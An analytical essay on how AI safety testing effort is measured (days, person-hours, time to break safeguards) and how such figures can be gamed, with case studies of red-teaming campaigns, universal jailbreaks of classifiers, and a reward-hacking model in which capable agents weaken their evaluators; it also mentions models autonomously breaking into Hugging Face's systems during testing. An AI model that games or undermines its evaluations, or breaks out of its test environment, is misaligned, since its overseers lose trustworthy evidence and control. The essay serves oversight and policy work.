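# Measures of AI safety evaluation effort and how they can be gamed

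## What days of testing show and what they leave out

A pre-release safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, before the public can use it. Testers look mostly for severe harms. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A developer's own staff do much of the testing. Outsiders do some too, including specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, government institutes, and academics whom the developer hires. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios news report of July 2026, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan points out that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

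Testing starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm with a model, by which steps and with which resources. One threat model might describe a lone chemist with a rented laboratory who needs help with a synthesis. Another might describe the AI system itself copying its own files out of the company's network. The tester then has to get the model to show its full ability. This work, called elicitation, is difficult. A model may fail a hacking exercise when asked once in a chat window but pass it when given a command line, good instructions and two hundred attempts. For elicitation, testers use better prompts, tools, extra training (fine-tuning) and more computing time. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs improvise as they try to make a system fail or misbehave.

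The developer then describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers two models released in April 2025, says the company's Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three areas. Readers of such a finding will want to know how hard the testers looked. An effort measure is a number meant to show this, and companies, newspapers and would-be lawmakers have mostly used the number of days spent testing.

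### How days became the public figure

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* in April 2023 that it had waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4, then its strongest model. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023), published in the Financial Times that month, reports that OpenAI had hired about 50 outside academics and experts to attack the model during that time. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, got it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent and, with the help of add-on tools, to find a place to make it. OpenAI used such findings to retrain GPT-4 before launch.

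Two years later, the six months were used to criticize OpenAI. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations, with fewer resources and less thorough work than before. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted the six months for GPT-4 with the days for the new o3. Some testers got less than a week, and one of them called this "reckless", as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed.

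Much of what the newspaper's sources complained about was which tests OpenAI ran and on which models, rather than how long testing took. OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. The sources said it had run these only on older and weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that testers were working on checkpoints, which are versions of a model that the company was still developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and that no standard requires fine-tuning. Automation is a fair answer to a complaint about days, since a program can do in an afternoon what used to take people a week, but it doesn't address the missing fine-tuning tests.

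METR's remarks on o3 are stronger evidence than anonymous complaints, because METR put its name to them and explained how limited testing could lower scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation effort. So at least one outside group thought its own result understated the model's capabilities, partly because it had little time.

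Still, the six months and the few days are not directly comparable. Each GPT-4 expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, according to Murgia. For fifty people, that comes to 500 to 2,000 hours, and the upper end is about what one full-time employee works in a year. OpenAI's own staff spent more hours on testing, but nobody has published how many. OpenAI was also changing the model during the six months, so security testers saw its answers become considerably safer as they worked. The 2025 figure covers only the time that particular groups had for particular tests. Testing probably did become less thorough, given how many people said so, but nobody can work out by how much from the two durations.

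By the summer of 2026, the complaint had spread beyond one company. Some evaluators told Axios that they now got days for testing instead of the weeks they once had. They also described a limit that the number of days doesn't show. Several groups often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they hit the cap quickly and can't run large tests however long they have access.

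### Waiting periods before internal use

All these were days before public release, so they leave out internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies internal deployment as a key source of both benefits and risks. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, 2026) argues that holding a model back from the public achieves little unless the company also holds back development and its own use of the model. This concern gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during safety testing, autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is no longer the important barrier.

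In November 2026 several people therefore proposed changing when the clock starts. On 11 November Anna Wang, posting as annawang (2026), published one such proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Under her scheme, the developer takes checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights (the numbers that make up the model). The clock starts when the hash is filed, and for the next X calendar days the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one specific incident.

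Developers may continue training during the wait. Wang considered blocking that too but decided against it, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, so a rule about testing time could reduce the amount of testing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to enhance the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei said may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan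 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

In Amodei's outline, the wait before a release is meant to slow AI development, and testing and auditing are a separate principle, so a 14-day wait does not mean 14 days of testing. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Days are the right unit for this purpose, because a day of waiting delays the next model equally whether or not any testing happens. The published estimates also treat the wait as a delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a 60 to 90 day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would push it back by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI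 by only 126 days*, ran a related model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. These estimates do not measure whether 14 days is long enough to find a dangerous behaviour.

### The case for counting days

One advantage of measuring testing in days is that anyone can check the figure. Under Wang's scheme, an auditor needs two dates and a fingerprint, whereas checking a claim about working hours would require timesheets and some way of knowing whether they were filled in honestly.

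A rich developer can hire ten times as many testers as a poor one, but it can't buy extra days in a fortnight. A fixed minimum also prevents the people who plan the launch from deciding how short testing can be, which seems useful given what reportedly happened with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a source says the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

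Short tests can also miss problems that take time to appear. Wang gives three examples: swarms of agents working together, long-horizon tasks, and memory. If a model starts to misbehave only in the second week of a project, running a thousand copies for three days won't show it, though it might if testers can simulate the passage of time well enough. The case people cite is GPT-4. Windows Central repeats a claim that testers found dangerous capabilities only two months in. If that is right, a test of a few days would have missed them.

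That anecdote supports less than it seems to. It rests on one unnamed person and doesn't separate elapsed time from hours worked. If the outside experts spread their hours evenly over the six months, they had worked roughly 170 to 670 hours by the end of the second month. Forty full-time people work 1,600 hours in a week. The discovery may have needed two months, or it may have needed a few hundred hours of skilled attention, which took two months because the experts were working part-time.

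The time needed to learn from real use is harder to shorten. Heather Frase, one of the GPT-4 testers, told Murgia that things behave differently in real use, and OpenAI conceded in 2023 that there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab. Patel (2026) makes a proposal based on a similar idea in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He supports Amodei's wait, but would have the developer release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Companies could still take time before the release to add safeguards. Patel's amendment specifies how the waiting period is spent, which a count of days alone would not show.

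### Two tests of fourteen days

The same number of testing days can cover very different amounts of work. Suppose two developers each report in a system card that they tested a new model for 14 days. At the first, two employees run off-the-shelf benchmarks once each at the default settings and spend the rest of the two weeks writing up the scores. Over ten eight-hour working days, they put in 160 hours between them. At the second, forty people, including virologists and professional hackers, put in 3,200 hours. They have enough computing power to fine-tune the model, give it hundreds of tries at every hard task and leave agents running through both weekends.

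Neither developer has cheated. Once the number counts for something, though, a developer can also pad it. Padding means raising an effort measure through work that adds little or no assurance, and a developer can pad a count of days without doing any work. A company can file the model's fingerprint and leave the model untested until the waiting period ends. It can count from the day a tester received a password, even if the connection was too slow to use for the first week. Or it can test an early, weaker checkpoint for a month and release a later one. A dated log of test runs would reveal the idle period, and a record of usage caps would reveal the slow connection. To catch the swapped model, an auditor can compare the fingerprints of the tested version and the version in use. Each check takes little effort, but the first two measure something other than days.

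Readers of a system card want assurance, meaning justified confidence that the testers would have found a dangerous ability or behaviour if it existed. More testing effort does not always provide more assurance. Suppose that all forty people at the second developer spend their 3,200 hours on chemical weapons. If they find nothing, readers learn a good deal about whether the model could help with chemical weapons, but almost nothing about whether it would sabotage the company's code.

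Five other measures could replace or supplement the count of days. Person-hours are the total hours that people spent on testing. Compute and agent runs measure the automated work, where an agent run is one complete attempt at a task by a model using tools. A count of testers, graded by expertise, distinguishes a virologist from an employee running a stock benchmark. Coverage of threat models is the share of plausible routes to harm that testers examined. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test has shown and the ability the model could show with the best available elicitation, so an estimate of it mostly describes what the effort achieved, not how much effort was made. As Goodhart's law predicts, any of the five may lose its meaning once people are rewarded or penalized based on it. This matters to regulators now that European law requires evaluations of the most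 powerful models.

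## Testing a candidate measure for ways to game it

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, and each country chose the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that he meant this as a throwaway joke, based on only limited observation.

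The shorter version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. Her subject is also closer to AI testing, because the audits she studied looked less at the students' education than at what the institution provided for it. An effort measure likewise describes what a developer put into looking for dangerous behaviour, and the public has to guess from that how good the search was.

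*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with a related law, arguably formulated before Goodhart's. Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The distortion matters most for safety testing. Inflating a count of testing hours misleads the public, but a company that rearranges its testing to produce more hours may also end up with worse tests.

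### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Only one of them needs anybody to cheat.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Suppose a regulator ranks a hundred developers by reported hours of testing, and each report equals the useful hours plus noise, such as timekeeping errors. The developer at the top probably did more useful work than most, but it probably also had errors in its favour. If reports average 1,000 hours, the noise averages zero, and useful hours and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then a developer reporting 2,000 hours did about 1,500 useful ones on average. Every inexact measure has this flaw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest form to correct for, because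 a statistician can discount high scores.

In the extremal variant, the measure is used outside the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In AI testing, going from ten runs of a task to a hundred may well bring out new behaviour, but going from a hundred thousand to a million may mostly repeat old failures. A capability curve, which plots scores against compute, can show where scores flatten. The turning point is hard to know beforehand, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate it in advance for the training of AI systems.

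The causal variant arises when a regulator forces the measure up and breaks its link to the goal. For example, the most thorough evaluations may run long because the testers keep finding leads worth following. A regulator who sees this and requires every evaluation to last thirty days will make evaluations longer without giving testers more leads.

The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals and covers most of what people mean by gaming. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them. Similarly, a developer that wants credit for having many testers could give log-ins to two hundred employees and have each type three prompts.

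These mechanisms often occur together, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses all four to review how language models' test scores go wrong. But the mechanisms call for different responses. Discounting a high figure corrects for noise, but the company with two hundred idle log-ins can offset the discount by issuing two hundred more.

A measure can stay useful under pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model pressure by keeping only the cases that score above a rising threshold. If the goal and the score's error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the average value of the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though the score gradually stops distinguishing between the top cases. They call this benign. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed error, where huge errors are much more common than a bell curve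 allows, and the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises.

Their model does not include cheating, but it suggests asking how much a reported figure can differ from the useful work behind it. A week has only 168 hours, so a tester who claims to have worked 400 is easy to catch. But a script can add a million pointless runs to a count of test runs overnight, and the total will look as plausible as an honest one.

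### What happens to the work that nobody rewards

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why with the example of a builder hired by a homeowner. The builder divides his effort between working carefully and finishing on time, but only timeliness can be measured. He finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on either task, and he is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus. If he takes no care at all, the job is worth nothing to the owner, however quickly he finishes.

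Suppose the owner pays a fixed wage. The builder gains nothing by favouring either task, so he is content to split his time as the owner asks. Now the owner adds a bonus for punctuality. Only time spent on punctuality earns extra money, and both tasks are equally tiring, so a builder who weighs only pay and effort puts all his time into punctuality. Care drops to zero, and so does the value of the job. The owner does best with the fixed wage, and a more accurate measure of punctuality wouldn't change that.

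The same shift can happen inside a testing team. Suppose a team has 100 staff-days for an evaluation. It spends 60 of them reading transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, and finds 0.2 faults a day. It spends the other 40 adding agent runs, at 500 a day, and automatic checks on these runs find 0.05 faults a day. The team can expect to find 12 + 2 = 14 faults, and it reports 20,000 runs.

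Then journalists start ranking developers by their number of runs, and managers move 40 staff-days from reading to running. The team can now expect to find 40 × 0.2 = 8 fewer faults by reading and 40 × 0.05 = 2 more by running. It accurately reports twice as many runs, 40,000, but the expected number of faults found falls from 14 to 8.

Real teams' rates wouldn't be this constant. The first day of reading probably turns up more than the sixtieth, and a team with very few runs might benefit from adding some, since without runs there is nothing to read. The harm comes from letting the ranking decide how a team splits its time between runs and reading.

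Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat a milder case, in which the worker gives some effort to both tasks anyway. Leaving out measurement noise, the best reward for the measurable task is

α = B<sub>m</sub> − k × B<sub>u</sub>

Here B<sub>m</sub> is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, B<sub>u</sub> is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasurable task, and k is how much effort the worker drops from the unmeasurable task for each unit added to the measurable one. In the invented team, each day of running replaces a day of reading, so k is 1. The sum is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, which is negative, so any reward for runs is too much.

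But k can also be negative. If setting up new runs makes people better at reading transcripts, and they then read more of them, a reward for runs encourages both. With a k of −0.5, the sum would be 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, three times the value of a day of running alone. A k near 1 seems more likely for a team with a fixed staff and a launch date two weeks away.

Whether regulators should stop rewarding measures of effort altogether depends on whether developers would test without the reward, as the builder works willingly for a fixed wage. AI developers have their own reasons to test, such as the fear of lawsuits and scandals, but if those reasons are weak, removing the reward could leave little testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest avoiding this choice by putting the measurable tasks into one job and the unmeasurable ones into another. A developer could let one team compete on counted runs and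 give another a protected budget of days for reading.

### Gaming a test and weakening it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent divides limited resources among many qualities of its work, and its evaluators score only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the agent works for the score rather than for what its designers want. A quality with true value w gets a weight of (1 − λ)w if nobody scores it, and λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluators score it with a reward r. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will generally put too little into the unscored qualities, whatever the training method.

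The size of the loss depends on λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Evaluators score one at its true value and undervalue the other by a fraction λ. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. At λ = 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80–20, and the total value of its work falls by about 5 percent. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is about 23 percent.

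The analysis above assumes that the agent takes the evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent uses some of its resources to make the evaluation worse, for example by producing work too intricate for the evaluator to judge. They conjecture that agents switch to this above some threshold of capability, because further honest work brings diminishing returns. Past the threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designers worse off. They give a partial argument for this and say they have not proved it.

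The shift of effort applies to companies too, since economists first worked it out for human contracts. For a company, λ would be the extent to which its managers test for the sake of the published figure instead of for safety. However, Wang and Huang can often inspect the program that scores an AI agent and calculate in advance which qualities the agent will neglect, which nobody can do with a company's managers.

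The conjecture about a threshold applies less well to companies. Wang and Huang write that economists have theorized about such damage to an evaluation system but "never cleanly observed" it in human organizations. That may be right for the precise mechanism in their model, but a company can weaken its evaluators without first becoming more capable. It can argue for a looser definition of a testing hour or put a lower cap on outside access. Outside evaluators who need the company's goodwill may not object, so a regulator has to watch for changes to the measurement rules as well as odd figures.

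### Six routes of gaming

Developers can distort an effort measure in at least six ways:

| Route | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Padding | Adds work that gives little or no assurance, such as rerunning tests whose results it already knows |
| Swapping hard work for easy work | Moves people from slow, useful tasks to quick ones that count just as much |
| Relabelling | Counts other work under the measure's name, such as ordinary debugging as safety testing |
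| Selective reporting | Publishes a flattering figure and leaves out the one that would put it in context |
| Shrinking the denominator | Raises a percentage by removing hard items from the list, such as a threat model it hasn't tested |
| Under-reporting | States less effort than it made, so that nobody expects as much next time |

English hospitals provide real cases of most of these. From 2001 the government published yearly star ratings of health service organizations, about 600 by the mid-2000s, based largely on targets such as waiting times. Managers of low scorers risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected the evidence of the ratings' effects.

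One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. As in the multitask model, effort moved from an unmeasured task to a measured one, but here the unmeasured task was also more urgent. Elsewhere, hospitals that had to move emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week the government measured, so the published figure didn't reflect a normal week. There is also anecdotal evidence that surgeons facing published death rates became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients. Turning these patients away removes them from the denominator of the death rate, but they stood to gain most from surgery.

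The best-known examples of under-reporting come from Soviet industry, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood quote a 1958 remark that a wise factory director would fulfil 105 percent of the plan but never 125.

It is hard to say how common gaming was, because nobody checked the figures systematically. A government inspectorate found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organizations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The true rates could be higher. A patient survey also suggests misreporting. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said so.

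Even so, the targets seem to have achieved something. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of those on the lists were waiting that long. Bevan and Hood accept that the reported improvement was dramatic but could not tell how much of it was genuine. AI regulators would have the same trouble if they required an effort measure without arranging for anyone to check it.

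### Published figures and legal minimums

The star ratings combined publicity with thresholds. In AI the two may well come separately, and they reward different things.

A developer that publishes a figure voluntarily wants to look good beside its rivals. It can choose which measure to publish and withhold a poor result. A higher figure usually looks better, with no upper limit, so the main temptations are padding and selective reporting. Padding also hurts honest developers. If one company reports 800 useful hours and another reports 5,000 padded ones, the first looks careless and may pad its own figure next time. Bevan and Hood describe a similar drift among hospitals, as those that had reported honestly learned that doing so put them at a disadvantage.

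A legal minimum gives developers a reason to reach it but little reason to exceed it. A developer below the minimum gains from relabelling just enough work to reach it, while one far above it can cut back. For example, English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, records showed a suspicious spike in arrivals at about eight minutes. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which raised the percentage but left rural patients waiting longer. If a law required 1,000 hours of testing per model, a cluster of reports at 1,010 hours would be a similar warning sign, although developers might have honestly done only what the law required.

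Developers have a reason to under-report their evaluation effort when the figure they report will become the standard for later evaluations. A regulator can create this incentive by basing the next minimum on current practice, but publicity can create it too. Newspapers judged OpenAI's later, shorter tests against the six months it spent testing GPT-4. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish a modest number, or none.

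### Four questions to put to any measure

1. What does the measure show if nobody games it? A count of days shows how long slow-developing behaviour had to appear, but very little about how hard anyone looked. If the honest figure says little about assurance, there is not much for an auditor to protect.

2. What is the cheapest way to raise it without adding assurance? For days, it is to leave the model idle until the period ends, which costs a company only the delay. The answer should include the price, because a trick that costs as much as real testing isn't much of a temptation.

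3. Who could check the figure, and would they want to find a problem? Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may overlook manipulation for that reason. An evaluator who hopes for continued access has a similar conflict.

4. What does the measure crowd out? Waiting takes up hardly any staff time, so a count of days displaces little other testing. A count of agent runs can take people away from reading transcripts, and in the invented team that cost six faults.

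## Counting person-hours

A person-hour is one person working for one hour. Ten testers who spend an eight-hour day on a model put in 80 person-hours, and so does one tester who works on it full-time for two weeks. The two invented fourteen-day tests are equal in days, but one took 160 person-hours and the other took 3,200. But somebody has to decide which hours count, and those decisions can make the total several times larger or smaller.

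### What goes into the total

The published totals mostly cover outsiders and leave out the developer's own staff, who probably work more hours. Even among outsiders, it isn't always clear who counts as a tester. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and a command line by itself, OpenAI tested whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how people without a biosafety background took two one-hour quizzes on the subject, one with the agent and one without. The results cover 167 completed quizzes, or up to 167 hours. Participants took 86 of those quizzes without the agent. A strict count of time spent using the model would exclude those hours, although the test needs them for comparison.

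The choice of which activities to count matters even more. Suppose an evaluator spends 120 hours designing a test, 30 hours running it, 200 hours reading transcripts and 50 hours writing up the results. It could honestly report 30 hours, 400, or several numbers in between. If it uses the same test on the next five models, it also has to decide whether to count the 120 design hours once or six times.

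A count of person-hours also doesn't show which version people tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times afterwards, and a configuration problem in the version it provided kept AISI from verifying the final set-up. AISI's hours of testing therefore don't show that the final safeguards worked.

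### Hours that developers have published

OpenAI (2025) reported in the GPT-5 system card that over 400 external testers and experts had worked more than 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each. The total covers campaigns on violent attacks, biological weapons, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). Readers cannot tell from the total how many hours each campaign received. OpenAI described the work of Microsoft's red team in different units: several weeks, more than 70 experts and almost a million conversations, many of them automated.

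Coverage of the ChatGPT agent launch shows how easily person-hour figures get muddled. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* described the testers as 16 PhD security researchers "who were given 40 hours" with the product. That could mean 40 person-hours in total (two and a half hours each) or 40 hours each (640 in total).

The 16 people and the 40 hours come from separate campaigns. According to OpenAI, the 16 people were experts with PhDs relevant to biosafety. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe, but OpenAI did not say how long they worked. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not say how many people FAR.AI used. If one person did all the testing, it took 40 person-hours, but if three people sat through every session, it took 120.

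VentureBeat also credited the red team with seven universal exploits, although it explained further down that AISI had found them. A discovery rate calculated from seven exploits in 640 hours would use two incorrect numbers.

OpenAI's 2026 documents rarely report hours. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop an attack that got past the cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, but it gives no hours for the other external campaigns against these safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, gives no hours. It mentions new rounds of automated red teaming and a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

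### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

If hours measure how well people searched, tests with more hours should find more. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers offer a rare chance to check this, because the company had outsiders attack them twice and published the hours both times. The classifiers are AI filters that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

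For the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that 183 people took an active part, which they define as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. In two months nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

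Participants didn't record their hours as they worked, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided time into slices of a fixed length, counted the slices in which each person had used the system, and multiplied by the slice length. With ten-minute slices, for example, someone who sent a single prompt would get ten minutes, and someone who spent an hour planning on paper would get nothing. To calibrate the estimate, the researchers paid participants $50 per response to report their own hours, and the total of almost $3,000 implies just under 60 responses. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives a figure near the low end of that range, over 3,000 hours, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the self-reports may have made the estimates too high.

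The second test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case.

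So about 4,700 hours turned up no universal jailbreak, and about 3,700 turned up one. This looks like evidence that hours predict nothing, but it could be luck. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turned up at random in both tests, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

P(none) = e<sup>−T/3,700</sup>

Even if the two systems had been equally easy to break, the invited testers would have had about a 28 percent chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours.

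The same formula shows what a test that finds no jailbreak can rule out. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one jailbreak, testers need about three times as many hours as one takes on average. Finding none in 4,720 hours therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only safeguards that such a group would break in less than about 1,600 hours on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red teaming on a successor system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The same calculation gives a limit of about 570 hours for that system.

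A constant rate is a simplification. The four successes on the last two days suggest that people learn as they go, which would make later hours more productive than earlier ones. The cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have helped.

The two tests also differed in ways unrelated to hours. The prototype in the invited test refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, making it much stricter than a filter a company could sell. Anthropic had since built versions that refused far less. For most of the invited test, people could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and retry once. In the public challenge, an automated grader gave them results as they worked, so they probably learned more per hour.

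Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only those who passed at least one question. A footnote gives the totals for all users as 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours, so Anthropic could truthfully have reported nearly three times as much effort. The users it left out spent about half an hour each, on average, and passed no questions. The smaller figure is the better one, but the filter makes this test harder to compare with the invited test, which defined active participants by queries and refusals instead of by success.

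### Time to break a safeguard

Other published tests don't show a clear relation between hours and findings either:

| Test | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, invited test | about 4,720 | No universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public challenge | about 3,700 | One universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | over 1,700 | No attack with full detail on all eight questions |
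| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | 40 | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.5 cybersecurity safeguards, AISI | 6 | One universal jailbreak |

The two figures in the table measure different things. AISI's experts took six hours to succeed, which indicates how well the safeguards held up. The invited testers never succeeded, so their 4,720 hours measure how much they tried. The targets and testers also differed, so the table doesn't show that six hours of testing were more effective than 4,720.

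AISI uses the time to success as a separate measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and over 7 hours to jailbreak the other, roughly 40 times as long. Expert time makes sense as a unit here because a skilled attacker would have to spend it too.

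The figure varies a lot within a single system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that published only the 5-hour figure would be reporting its best-defended area.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also presents the comparison between the two models in grander terms, describing the rise from minutes to hours as happening "between model generations" and calling it a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI itself stresses that progress has been uneven and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems.

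AISI's expert broke the weaker model in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, while the stronger model required a new attack that took seven hours. The 10 minutes exclude whatever time somebody else spent discovering the vulnerability. If the seven-hour attack leaked and the developer didn't fix the hole, the next attacker might need only minutes. Time to break therefore depends on the date of the test, and it can fall without any change to the model.

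A developer that publishes a time to break wants it to be high, and can raise it by hiring weaker testers or telling them less. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Access can also save testers time. When AISI tested ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave it the private reasoning of the monitoring models and the text of OpenAI's policies, which made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. A time to break means little unless the developer also states who the testers were and what they could see.

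Tests that find nothing have no time to success to report, so they need separate treatment. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a paper on a ranking by FAR.AI, reports a lower bound for them. It measures how many dollars an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks one by one should expect to spend before finding a universal one. Where no candidate worked, the table gives the cost as more than $14,200, at 95 percent confidence. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic could describe its invited test the same way, as an expected time to break of more than about 1,600 hours. That sounds less impressive than thousands of hours without a breach, but it is closer to what the test established.

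### When software does the testing

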